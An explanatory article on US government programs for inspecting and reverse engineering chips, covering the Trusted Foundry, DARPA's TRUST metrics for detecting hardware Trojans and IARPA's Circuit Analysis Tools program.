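# US Government Programs for Chip Inspection and Reverse Engineering

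## Why governments inspect chips and how a chip is read

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon carrying transistors and the stacked layers of wiring that connect them. Armed forces rely on chips for radar, navigation, encryption and weapons guidance, and buy most of them from commercial companies whose factories may be anywhere in the world. A buyer who was not in the factory has difficulty knowing what a chip contains. Since 2007 the United States has funded research on this problem, much of it on invasive analysis, which opens or alters the chip. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran programs called TRUST and IRIS. Its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran Circuit Analysis Tools and RAVEN. The earliest of these programs grew out of concern that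 others were making America's chips.

### From design file to finished part

Most firms that design chips no longer make them. They produce a layout, a file that fixes the shape and position of every transistor and wire, and send it to a foundry, a factory that builds chips to other firms' designs. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) attributes this division of labor to cost, since a single design house could not afford the equipment and know-how of a modern plant. Mask makers use the layout to produce a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a wafer, a silicon disc that holds many copies of the chip. Workers then cut up the wafer, seal each chip in a package, test it and ship it, often from yet another country.

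A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. It might disable the chip at a later date or leak an encryption key. *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, 2010) examines which parties in the supply chain a customer has to trust. Designers buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms, and any of these blocks could contain a Trojan. An attacker could also alter a mask at the foundry or swap genuine chips for doctored ones in transit. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar consider final testing trustworthy only when customers do it in their own test centers.

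They also trust the big commercial vendors' design software, though not everyone does. In Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008), Dean Collins, then deputy director of DARPA's microelectronics office, pointed out that it can contain modules written abroad. An attack also doesn't require a hostile company. According to Dorschel and colleagues, one person with access to the files, either at the foundry or before they reach it, could swap one small logic element for another, and the normal production process would build the change into the chip.

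Ordinary factory tests are a poor defense against added circuitry because they check that a chip does what it should, not whether it can do anything else. Collins estimated that 1,000 extra transistors would probably go unnoticed in a chip with a billion. An attacker can also design a Trojan to stay dormant until it meets a rare condition that test signals are unlikely to trigger. Engineers derive their tests from the clean design, so even tests that catch every manufacturing fault are not guaranteed to detect circuitry added to it, as Tehranipoor and Koushanfar observe.

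Counterfeits are a more everyday problem, and different kinds need different checks. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), Brett Hamilton of the Navy's Crane laboratory in Indiana distinguished counterfeits that come from the original maker from those that don't. The first group includes used chips sold as new, rejects that failed the maker's tests, and unlicensed extra production. The second group consists of clones, which an unknown foundry makes to mimic the original. Clones are copied through reverse engineering or from stolen designs, and their function may be altered. Comparing a chip's circuit with the original design could well expose a clone, but it wouldn't expose a worn-out original, whose circuit is correct.

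### The Trusted Foundry and the 2005 warning

The Defense Department tried to control where its chips were made before it tried to inspect them. For years the National Security Agency (NSA) had made sensitive chips in its own plant, but the plant fell behind commercial technology, and keeping it current would have cost too much. On 10 October 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz set out a strategy for trusted chips whose five goals included near-term supply and research. To meet the near-term need, the department and NSA contracted with IBM in 2004 for access to its most advanced production lines, under the name Trusted Foundry.

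Under the "take or pay" contract, the government prepaid for a set amount of production each year and lost whatever it did not use. Some plant staff held security clearances up to Secret. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Foundry* (2006), a budget document, describes ten one-year options running through fiscal 2013. The department's fiscal 2012 budget document of the same title puts the cost at $53.0 million in fiscal 2010 and $35.5 million in fiscal 2011.

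*High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), by a Defense Science Board task force advising the Secretary of Defense, warned that this would not be enough. Military buyers' share of the chip market had fallen from 7 percent in the 1970s to 1 or 2 percent, so they could no longer steer it. A new advanced factory cost close to $3 billion, and Taiwan held about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity. The task force expected the United States to have 16 advanced plants by the end of 2005, but thought that only one for certain, and at most three, could make trusted parts for the Defense Department.

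The task force also judged that nobody could add trust to a chip after fabrication, because "electrical testing and reverse engineering cannot be relied upon" to find unwanted changes. Later research programs set out to overturn this claim, and the published basis for it is thin. The task force cited a briefing by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, and reproduced one slide from it. Goodall argued that testing every possible signal is probably computationally intractable, and that any imaging method would have to resolve single transistors through the package and the upper layers. Those are good reasons to doubt non-destructive methods, but the slide doesn't address taking a chip apart.

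The evidence for the threat was also indirect. As an example of what a foreign service might do, the Defense Science Board described how Soviet agents in the early 1980s intercepted typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to capture every document typed. The agents were patient and skilled at tampering with hardware, but the example doesn't show that they could tamper with chips. The board based its case mainly on the opportunity for tampering, which was growing as production moved abroad.

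The board called the Trusted Foundry a good start and a temporary measure. The program protected only the steps inside the foundry, but the board also rated design, mask making and delivery as high-risk. It also did little to protect the commercial off-the-shelf parts that make up most of the electronics in weapons. Defense One reported that Brian Cohen of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, told a House subcommittee in 2007 that large foreign firms could not easily get clearances for their plants and staff.

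The Defense Department also depended on one company. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testified for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the department had accredited 64 trusted suppliers by August 2014 but that only IBM offered the leading-edge technology it needed. In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company. The sale voided the security clearances of both IBM sites. GlobalFoundries promised to keep serving the government until at least 2018, but at the National Academies workshop Kerry Bernstein of DARPA said the trusted foundry era was over for the most advanced chips.

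A later Defense Science Board task force found the capital cost of building a government plant unworkable and urged a strategy that did not rely on trust alone, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*. By July 2022, congressional committee language reproduced in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* described a policy of "quantifiable assurance", which draws on data from commercial chipmakers' own processes. The Defense Department is also still pursuing domestic supply. *DMEA Issues Solicitation $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract* (Jamison, 2026) reported a new contract vehicle worth up to $500 million for access to US foundries. The same month, Intel finished a defense-backed program tied to 18A, one of its advanced manufacturing processes, according to *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* (Hsiao, 2026).

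Even so, the chips themselves still need to be inspected. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar wrote that the choice is between making the whole fabrication process trustworthy, which they thought prohibitively expensive and nearly impossible, and verifying the chips when they come back.

### How a chip is read

Verifying a chip by looking inside it takes a long series of steps, most of which destroy the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 peer-reviewed papers, describes the usual sequence.

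The analyst first opens the package. Most packages are plastic, which the analyst removes with acid; metal lids are milled off. The analyst then often cuts straight down through one chip, destroying it, to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of.

The next step is delayering, which means removing the chip's layers one at a time so that each can be examined under a microscope. Laboratories use liquid chemicals, polishing, plasma or ion beams, often in combination. The surface has to stay flat across the whole chip, and the operator has to stop at the right depth because going too far permanently destroys the next layer.

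A scanning electron microscope images each exposed layer. Its field of view is tiny compared with a chip, so it captures the layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. The right settings vary by layer and instrument. Faster imaging reduces image quality, and the time needed to image an advanced chip is itself a research problem.

Software then uses the overlaps between tiles to stitch them into one picture per layer. It stacks the layers so that the vertical connections between them, called vias, line up with the right wires. A small misalignment can attach a via to the wrong wire.

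At this point the analyst has only a set of pictures. Segmentation then labels each pixel as wire, via or transistor. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that neural networks do this better than older image processing, though noise and uneven images still cause problems. A network trained on one chip also tends to do badly on another, since materials and shapes change between manufacturers and generations. Karadağ and colleagues expect people to keep correcting the output by hand. They also point out that the usual accuracy scores count pixels, which is the wrong unit. A few wrong pixels at the edge of a wire are harmless, but the same number across a narrow gap can make two separate wires appear joined.

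Software uses the labeled layers to extract a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. It identifies standard cells, the small stock logic elements that designers use to build most digital chips, and traces the wires between them. The result is a flat list that can contain millions of gates, with no names or indication of what any part does.

The next step depends on whether the analyst has a reference design, the trusted design file to compare with the manufactured chip. An analyst who has one looks for differences, and can often compare images with the layout directly, cell by cell. This works better than the Defense Science Board expected in 2005, but it can miss some changes. Dorschel and colleagues studied a public set of electron microscope images of four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm technology nodes. (A node is a manufacturing generation;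 smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) Their method caught every substituted cell that earlier researchers had planted in those chips. Yet in all four they also found pairs of cells with different logical functions that look the same, or very nearly, in the images, and such pairs were more common at the smaller nodes. A chip can therefore match its layout perfectly in the images most laboratories would take and still have a changed function, though more expensive imaging might distinguish some of these pairs.

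Without a reference design, the analyst has to infer what the circuit does. The analyst uses software to group gates that seem to belong together, match the groups against a library of known parts such as adders and registers, and try to recover the control logic that sets the order and timing of operations. Karadağ and colleagues found much published work on grouping and matching but little on the later stages, where an expert still has to interpret the results by hand. Almost all published algorithms assume an error-free netlist, but the earlier steps produce netlists with errors.

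Public research is also well behind current manufacturing. Most of the papers in the survey that name a node deal with chips between 180 and 28 nm, generations introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four deal with 22 nm or below, and none deals with the newest transistor type, in production since about 2022. Government laboratories may be able to do more than the open literature shows.

### Three jobs for the same tools

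A laboratory with this equipment can do at least three jobs, which differ mostly in what the analyst knows at the start.

Failure analysis means locating and explaining a defect in a chip. The analyst usually has the design and a symptom, such as a failed electrical test that points to one part of the circuit, so they rarely need to image the whole chip. They open it at the suspect spot to find the defect, such as a broken via or a short circuit.

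When analysts inspect a chip against a known design, they start without a symptom to show them where to look. A change could be anywhere, or there may be none, so they have to check everything that matters. However, they can compare every image with the design. The hard part is telling real changes from dust, bad polishing and ordinary defects, so the quality of an inspection depends on how many changes it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Analysts may well end up using failure analysis to investigate a suspicious spot.

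An analyst reverse engineering an unknown chip has no reference design to check the work against, so a tracing error can pass unnoticed into the netlist and confuse everything that follows. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) notes, however, that the analyst can sometimes pick out a region of interest and ignore the rest of the chip. Commercial firms were doing this kind of work before the government programs began. Collins told Defense One that companies could already take a chip apart and list exactly what was in it, but that it could take six months.

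The tools overlap so much that money spent on one job tends to pay for part of the others. Collins expected chipmakers to take an interest in DARPA's inspection methods, since a better way to measure a chip also helps with quality control. The steps that recover a netlist for a security check can also extract a rival's design secrets or reveal a chip's weaknesses to an attacker.

### One clean chip and the rest of the batch

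Suppose the inspection goes perfectly and the chip matches its design. The laboratory has now destroyed the one chip it knows to be good.

How much a teardown of one chip reveals about the others depends on where a Trojan would have entered. If someone altered the design file, or the only set of masks, every chip in the batch carries the change, and one careful teardown should find it. But an attacker who expects a teardown can put the Trojan into only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) assumes such an attacker at the foundry, who does not have to track which chips are altered because the Trojan can activate by itself. Swapping some of the chips during delivery has the same effect. In *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, Collins (2007) lists determining whether all the chips on a single wafer are identical as one of the main technical challenges.

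A small random sample will often miss a Trojan that is present in only a few chips. If a fraction *f* of a large batch is altered and the laboratory destroys *n* randomly chosen chips to inspect them, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1 percent of the chips altered, a sample of ten contains no altered chips about 90 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent takes 299 chips, assuming inspection detects every altered chip in the sample.

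Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because an error in delayering is irreversible and the lost data has to come from another sample. Combining data from several chips into one picture assumes that the chips are identical, which is what the inspector was trying to find out.

Imaging every chip without damaging it would avoid these problems. X-ray and infrared methods can do so in principle, but Dorschel and colleagues find that they still either need a particle accelerator as a light source or lack the resolution. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a cheaper compromise, in which inspectors record the power consumption of a few chips, take those chips apart to confirm that they are clean, and then compare every other chip's power consumption with theirs. This reveals a large Trojan, but the effect of a very small one is lost in the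 normal variation between chips.

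## DARPA's TRUST program and the search for changes to a known design

Through its TRUST in Integrated Circuits program, DARPA tried to find out how good chip inspection could get if contractors had to prove their methods by measurement. The Defense Science Board had written in 2005 that the military could not rely on reverse engineering to find unwanted changes, and Collins included that judgment in his slides when he presented DARPA's plans in March 2007. DARPA gave contractors chips and design files with secret changes in them, counted how many changes they found and how many sound parts they wrongly flagged, and raised the pass mark every year. According to Defense One, the agency eventually wanted to give officials who buy chips a number for how far they could trust a part, to weigh alongside its price and availability.

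Collins assumed that the adversary was a state with a modern chip industry and was skilled, patient and well staffed. Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which designed the scoring, assumed in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* that the adversary could alter a chip and asked only whether anyone could detect the alteration. They also ruled out trusting a supplier on its record, because an adversary may leave a hundred designs alone and alter the one that matters. Inspectors therefore have to check each design separately.

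DARPA also decided to look for any change, whether or not it was a Trojan. Inspectors only have to compare the chip with the reference design to find a change, but they have to work out what a group of transistors does to decide whether it is malicious.

### The three tasks

Each of TRUST's tasks involved a version of the design that the government trusted and a later version that untrusted parties had handled. The tasks differed in where the untrusted step came in the process.

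The design task dealt with application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one particular use. The government trusted the specification but not the finished layout, because the layout was made with commercial design software and included ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. Collins suggested in DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) that this was perhaps the hardest of the three tasks. Like factory tests, design tools generally don't look for functions that nobody asked for. The tools also contain many millions of lines of proprietary code, change version constantly and may have to contact their vendor to work. One partial remedy was to run the same design through different vendors' tools and look for discrepancies, but that doesn't help much with purchased blocks, which often contain functions the customer never uses.

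For the foundry task, the government trusted the layout but not the factory, so the layout served as the reference for inspecting the chips. The contractors had to inspect chips at the 90 nm node and below, with nine or more layers, and could delayer only one device. Honest foundries also make changes. Wilt and colleagues gave the example of "fill" and "cheese", which alter the metal so that the layers polish better. A useful comparison has to exclude these changes and still detect an unexpected wire.

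The third task concerned field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuit the customer sets after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. Collins said they were the dominant chip in modern weapons and that factories abroad made nearly all of them. An attacker could alter the chip, the design or the bitstream, and could also reprogram the part in the field. Only the manufacturer's proprietary tools could turn a design into a bitstream, and nobody had an independent way to check the result. Collins wanted independent ways to check it and to confirm that the bitstream had loaded correctly, that nobody had modified it afterwards and that the FPGA was the one the customer expected.

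### The teams and the money

DARPA kept the contractors who searched for changes separate from the groups that made and scored the tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, which devised the changes. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) produced the test articles, the chips and design files that the contractors had to search. Johns Hopkins measured how well the contractors did.

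Raytheon, the largest participant in the search, was the system integrator and worked on all three tasks with BAE Systems, Analytic Solutions, R3 Logic and Cadence. Luna Innovations took the FPGA task. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* describes the company's products as based on an ability to evaluate an FPGA design directly, which goes further than the usual check that a bitstream hasn't changed since the designer generated it. A third group, made up of Xradia, Stanford University, Argonne National Laboratory and ISI, worked on X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image of a chip from X-ray views.

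The separation wasn't perfect. ISI made the test articles and also belonged to the X-ray group, and Collins did not explain how DARPA kept the two roles apart. USC Information Sciences Institute's *A sampling of current and former R&D projects and federal agency sponsors* lists a DARPA chip-trust project in which an ISI "black hat" team built benchmark Trojans and analyzed the searchers' capabilities, so the institute may have helped with the scoring as well. Cadence sells the kind of design software that the design task treated as suspect.

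Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists announced TRUST contracts worth about $46 million for USC and Raytheon. DARPA awarded USC, the only bidder, $13 million for test articles on 26 October 2007, with work due to end in February 2012. Five days later Raytheon received $11.9 million for the first phase, after a competition that drew 29 proposals. It won $10.7 million each for the second phase, in December 2008, and the third, in February 2010, with completion of the third due a year later. DARPA also recorded $386,000 for Lincoln Laboratory's TRUST work in fiscal 2009. The full cost was presumably higher, since these figures leave out Luna, the X-ray group and Johns Hopkins.

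The first trial began in January 2008. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008), DARPA sent Raytheon, Luna and Xradia four identical versions of a chip containing malicious circuitry and gave them until the end of May to find as much of it as they could.

Testers could not find changes to a design by feeding the chip inputs and watching the outputs. IEEE Spectrum considered a Trojan triggered by one particular 512-bit number. There are 2<sup>512</sup> such numbers, about 1.3 × 10<sup>154</sup>, and the tester wouldn't know that the trigger was 512 bits long. Collins expected Raytheon to use an elaborate form of Boolean equivalence checking, which uses logic to determine whether two circuits always give the same outputs, without trying every input. This method needs two circuits to compare, so in the foundry task someone first had to recover the second circuit from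 the chip.

### Two error rates and a worked example

TRUST scored its contractors on two numbers. The probability of detection, *P*<sub>d</sub>, is the share of real changes that a method finds. The probability of false alarm, *P*<sub>fa</sub>, is the share of unchanged elements that it wrongly flags. Neither is very informative alone, because a method that flagged every transistor would have perfect detection. Wilt and colleagues therefore judged a method by the curve that relates the two as the analyst varies the alarm threshold.

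The result also depends on what counts as an element. Collins showed this in 2007 with the example of a chip that has a million transistors, 2,048 of which form an adder, a circuit that adds two numbers. In the example, an attacker has tampered with two of the adder's transistors.

Suppose the inspector tests individual transistors, finds one of the two rogue ones and wrongly flags four good ones. Then:

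*P*<sub>d</sub> = 1/2 = 50%

*P*<sub>fa</sub> = 4/10<sup>6</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

Now suppose the inspector tests the adder's function instead, sees that it gives a wrong answer and condemns the whole block. Both rogue transistors are inside it, but so are 2,046 good ones:

*P*<sub>d</sub> = 2/2 = 100%

*P*<sub>fa</sub> = (2,048 − 2)/10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.0 × 10<sup>−3</sup>

The functional test has perfect detection but produces about 500 times as many false alarms. The buyer can learn from it that something is wrong with the adder, but not what or where.

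Even the 100 percent figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that the test triggers the fault. Tatum (2015), in *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes the example as a 64-bit adder that gets the 61st bit wrong in one possible output. Two 64-bit inputs have 2<sup>128</sup> possible combinations, so a tester could easily miss the bad one. Another of Collins's slides shows that a trigger like this needs little circuitry. A comparator checks the incoming data for the value 234, and when it appears, an extra gate flips the signal that permits writing to memory. The chip behaves normally at 233 and 235.

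The adder example in Collins's slides illustrates how the scoring works and does not measure anyone's performance. Tatum calls it the first TRUST experiment, but it cannot have been, because the slides are from 7 March 2007, the day DARPA invited the proposals that led to Raytheon's contract and more than seven months before the first awards.

### The pass marks

Tatum makes a similar mistake, introducing the program's most complete published figures as the results of the adder test. The first four rows below are Tatum's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

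| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Probability of false alarm | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Transistors in the chip | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Time allowed (hours) | 480 | 240 | 120 |
| Transistors per hour | about 210 | about 4,200 | about 417,000 |
| False flags allowed on a clean chip | 100 | 100 | 50 |

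These numbers are targets. Wilt and colleagues listed the Phase 1 numbers in March 2008 as go/no-go milestones, which a contractor had to meet to continue. Collins's paper from the same conference presents the program's goals in a figure titled "TRUST Go/No-go metrics". A 2,048-transistor adder could hardly have produced results for a 50-million-transistor chip.

Tatum's table probably covers only the ASIC design task. Wilt and colleagues gave a Phase 1 detection target of 80 percent for that task, but 90 percent for the foundry and FPGA tasks. The other Phase 1 figures were the same for all three. The numbers for Phases 2 and 3 come only from Tatum, but they are consistent with DARPA's web page *TRUST*, which describes three one-year phases with more transistors, less time and stricter error rates in each.

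The required speed rises 2,000-fold between the first phase and the last, because the chip is 500 times larger and the time allowed falls from 480 hours to 120. Those hours covered human and machine time together. If the machines ran day and night, the work would take 20 days in the first phase and five in the last, compared with the six months that Collins said a commercial teardown could take. In Phase 3 the contractors would have to process about 116 transistors every second, averaged over the whole job from opening the package to comparing the last wire. People could not look at every transistor at that speed, so they would see only what the software flagged.

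The permitted false-alarm rate falls by a factor of 1,000, but the chip grows by a factor of 500, so the number of false flags on a clean chip only drops from 100 to 50. An analyst with a microscope could still manage a list of that length. If the rate had stayed at 10<sup>−3</sup>, the list would have had 50,000 entries.

Even TRUST's final target allowed a contractor to miss one altered transistor in every hundred, but some of the publicity promised more. Newswise's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, a press notice for the IEEE Spectrum article, raised the prospect of "a guaranteed method" for telling whether a chip contained a kill switch.

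### From transistors to a whole chip

A buyer wants to know whether to accept the chip, and can't determine that directly from a score for individual transistors. Collins listed the relationship between the transistor and chip levels among the program's main technical challenges. A simple calculation illustrates the basic difficulty, assuming that errors on different transistors are independent.

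The chance that a clean chip with *N* transistors produces no false flags is (1 − *P*<sub>fa</sub>)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*N*·*P*<sub>fa</sub></sup>. At the Phase 3 targets, this is *e*<sup>−50</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup>. If a single flag were enough to reject a chip, inspectors would reject virtually every clean chip. For a clean 50-million-transistor chip to have a 50% chance of passing without a flag, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, roughly 70 times stricter than the target.

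Detection, by contrast, becomes more likely as the number of transistors grows. If a Trojan has *k* transistors, the chance of flagging at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>d</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>. Even at the Phase 1 *P*<sub>d</sub> of 80 percent, the chance is 96 percent for two transistors and 99.97 percent for five. A method can therefore miss many individual transistors and still detect most Trojans, provided someone follows up the flags.

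The follow-up is harder when the Trojan is small. A clean chip at the Phase 3 limit would produce about 50 flags, give or take seven. A Trojan of 1,000 transistors would add about 990 more, probably close together, and would be easy to notice. A two-transistor change would add only two, leaving the total within the normal range, so the analyst would have to examine every flag closely enough to tell a deliberate change from a speck of dust.

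The independence assumption is also doubtful. A badly polished patch can hide every transistor beneath it, in which case the Trojan's extra transistors don't provide extra chances to catch it. The same problem arises when inspectors combine several methods. Wilt and colleagues warned that multiplying the methods' error rates could overstate the combined detection rate, since two methods may miss the same thing. They proposed a Bayesian network instead, a statistical model that represents how one measurement's result depends on another's.

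Wilt and colleagues also calculated how many altered transistors a test article must contain to establish a given detection rate. To show with 90 percent confidence that a method detects at least 90 percent of altered transistors, the article needs at least 21 altered transistors, and the contractor has to find all 21. (In their formula, the lower bound on the detection rate, raised to the power 22, must equal 0.1, and 0.9<sup>22</sup> is just under that.) If the article has 1,000 altered transistors, the contractor has to find 913. By the same formula, establishing Phase 3's 99 percent detection rate takes at least 229 altered transistors, all detected.

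To demonstrate a false-alarm rate of 10<sup>−3</sup>, a contractor who raises no false alarms needs a test article with at least 2,302 transistors. On a chip with 100,000 transistors, up to 87 false alarms are acceptable, slightly fewer than the 100 that the rate alone would suggest. The rate is harder to demonstrate for methods that give one verdict for the whole chip, such as comparing its power consumption with that of a clean one. Each chip then supplies only one data point, so the contractor would need about 2,300 clean chips.

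Counting transistors suits the foundry task best because an analyst comparing a chip with its layout is already looking at transistors and wires. In other tasks, the scorers had to convert the contractor's findings into transistor counts. For an FPGA, the contractor reported altered logic elements, and the scorers assigned each a number of transistors. For a purchased block with a suspect layout, the contractor described the changed function in words, and the scorers, who knew what the red team had done, looked up how many transistors the change involved.

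A more serious weakness is that the measure gives most weight to the largest Trojans, which are usually the easiest to find. A team that found every transistor of a 1,000-transistor Trojan but missed a 10-transistor Trojan entirely would score 1,000 out of 1,010, or 99 percent, and the buyer would still have a Trojan in the chip. The published targets set no minimum for the share of whole Trojans found, so a contractor could have met every target and still missed the small, well-hidden ones.

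### What is known about the results

No measured results from TRUST appear to be public. DARPA's web page describes the metrics and phases but gives no scores, and the outcome of the January 2008 trial doesn't seem to have been published either. DARPA's Carl McCants was due to speak about TRUST and its successor, IRIS, at an IARPA event in July 2011, but the slides released from it, *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011), cover only IARPA's new program. Some of the technical papers may have gone into conference proceedings with restricted circulation.

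The contracts had go/no-go milestones, and DARPA paid Raytheon to continue after Phase 1 and again after Phase 2, so Raytheon probably met the early targets or came close enough to satisfy the agency. This is weak evidence, since an agency can relax its own milestones. It also does not show whether Raytheon met the Phase 3 targets, which were the largest jump. They required a hundredfold increase in speed over Phase 2 and a hundredfold cut in the false-alarm rate.

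IARPA's TIC program suggests that detecting malicious circuitry was still an unsolved problem. Dennis Polla presented the program five months after Raytheon's last phase was due to end. He wanted near 100 percent assurance that chips from foreign foundries contained no malicious circuitry, and he encouraged verification ideas different from those in TRUST and IRIS. TIC's main idea was split manufacturing, in which a commercial foundry makes the transistors and a secure US plant adds the wiring, so that the foundry never sees the full design. IARPA also wanted to keep its designs secret, so TIC would have been useful even if inspection were perfect. But IARPA would have had less reason to pay for new verification methods if it believed DARPA had solved the detection problem.

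Seery (2014) reported in *Complex VLSI Feature Comparison for Commercial Microelectronics Verification* that the Air Force Research Laboratory's Mixed Signal Design Center in Ohio had installed the process, but that nobody had tried it on real-world circuits beyond TRUST's own test cases. This was three years after the program's last phase. Whatever scores the contractors achieved were for test articles made for the purpose, where the scorers had the original design and knew every change. Inspectors may have neither the original design nor a list of changes for a part of doubtful origin from a military warehouse.

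Seery set out to close this gap with a process that checks individual library cells at the level of transistors and the whole circuit at the level of gates. A year later, *Gate-Level Commercial Microelectronics Verification with Standard Cell Recognition* (Hsia, 2015) described software to resolve conflicts that people had encountered when using commercial tools for this kind of checking. The software succeeded 90 percent of the time on circuits of up to 650 transistors. That figure is one of the few public numbers on TRUST-style checking, but it isn't a fair test of what Raytheon built, because it comes from a student's program with its own measure of success. The Phase 3 target was for chips about 77,000 times larger than the largest of these circuits.

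The program's best-documented product is its ability to make tests. When DARPA needed test articles for IRIS, it went back to ISI. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) quotes DARPA's explanation that the institute already had the team, laboratories and agreements with commercial chip vendors from its work on TRUST.

### The Air Force thesis and its criticism

Tatum's thesis is the most detailed public critique of TRUST. Tatum mainly argued that the program compares circuits at the logic-gate level and so misses physical changes that could make a chip fail, and recommended that DARPA also test at the transistor level.

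Tatum drew small circuits in Cadence's design software and ran its layout-versus-schematic check, which extracts one netlist from the circuit diagram and another from the layout and tries to match them. The transistors were 600 nm in size, much larger than those on the 90 nm chips in TRUST's foundry task. Tatum had no manufactured chips to work with. All the matching results come from Cadence's commercial check, so they show how TRUST's own tools would behave only to the extent that those tools work the same way.

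As a baseline, Tatum built an inverter, a NAND gate and an XOR gate, and the diagram matched the layout for all three. Tatum then compared homemade gates with ones from a university library. Two XOR gates with the same function but different internal arrangements failed to match. Two NAND gates with the same arrangement matched at first, but no longer matched after Tatum renamed the output of one from Y to Z.

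Tatum concluded that TRUST would wrongly flag equivalent circuits as different. The renamed output is a poor argument for this, because a netlist recovered from a real chip has no names, so any tool that compares one with a design has to work without them. Whether the XOR result is an error depends on the task. If a foundry received one arrangement of an XOR gate and built another, it changed the chip, and TRUST was supposed to catch any change. Flagging the difference would be a mistake only in the design task, which checks whether two versions of a circuit do the same thing.

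The check matched the NAND gates even though their transistors were different sizes. Tatum took this as good news because it meant that designers could safely use library parts, but it should worry an inspector. A transistor's size affects how strongly and how fast it switches, so someone could make a chip unreliable by resizing a few transistors, without adding or removing anything. Engineers can usually set such a check to compare sizes as well, so this may be a matter of configuration, but an inspection would have to get that setting right.

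Tatum then tested wiring. Neighboring conductors in a chip store a little charge between them, an effect called parasitic capacitance. Too much of it slows signals. Adding this capacitance to the netlists made no difference to the match, because the rules file made the software discard it. Tatum also connected two inverters with a normal wire, a wide one, a long one, and one both long and wide. All four layouts produced the same netlist.

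The final experiment was meant to test larger designs, including a 16-bit processor and an encryption circuit. It failed on the first and simplest design because the laboratory didn't have the right software library, so the most complicated circuit in Tatum's results is a single XOR gate.

The criticism is correct about netlists, since a wire ten times too long still connects the same two points. But the proposed remedy doesn't follow, because Tatum's own netlists described individual transistors and still didn't reveal the altered wires. To find those, an inspector has to compare the shapes in the chip with those in the layout, or calculate the recovered circuit's electrical behavior.

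The criticism also probably does not apply to TRUST as a whole. Tatum had the Air Force laboratory's version of the process in mind, which may well have compared gates. Wilt and colleagues, however, defined the program's targets for individual transistors and wires, and described the foundry task as recovering every layer of the chip and comparing it with the layout. Analysts who do this can see the wire's length and width. They lose that information only if they keep just a netlist derived from the images and discard the images themselves.

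Some changes are harder to see than a long wire. Brookings (2016) described compromises in which an attacker adds no circuitry but subtly alters the electrical behavior of certain transistors, so that someone who knows where to look can decrypt data coming off the chip. Software running on the chip would not reveal the change, and the netlist could match the design exactly. Wilt and colleagues included the implanted regions of the silicon, which determine how a transistor behaves, among the structures an inspector might have to recover. Dorschel and colleagues cite work from 2014 on reverse engineering circuits that differ only in those regions, so at least some laboratories can find such changes. The missing results would have shown, among other things, whether any TRUST contractor could find them in a chip of 50 million transistors in 120 hours.

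## IARPA's Circuit Analysis Tools program and the tools Sandia received

Even with good software, a chip inspection depends on the instruments that supply the images and measurements. While DARPA was still raising the scores required to pass in TRUST, IARPA set out to improve those instruments through its Circuit Analysis Tools (CAT) program. CAT accepted proposals until December 2009, then paid companies and universities to build machines for examining, testing and altering chips with features too small for existing equipment.

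### Why an intelligence agency paid for laboratory equipment

According to IARPA's *Circuit Analysis Tools*, the program aimed to keep the government's capabilities in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Manufacturers were preparing to make chips at the 22 nm node, and analysis tools had fallen behind. IARPA also wanted tools that would work on stacked chips, where one piece of silicon hides another.

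In its official answers to bidders, *Circuit Analysis Tools (CAT) BAA Questions* (2009), IARPA said its goal for fast imaging came from the need to evaluate commercial circuits before using them in government systems. William Vanderlinde managed the program until 2012. His biography from ISC High Performance, a supercomputing conference, lists work on supply-chain assurance and an earlier post as technical director of a Defense Department microelectronics laboratory. An intelligence agency could also use these tools to study other countries' chips, though neither IARPA's program page nor its answers to bidders mentions this.

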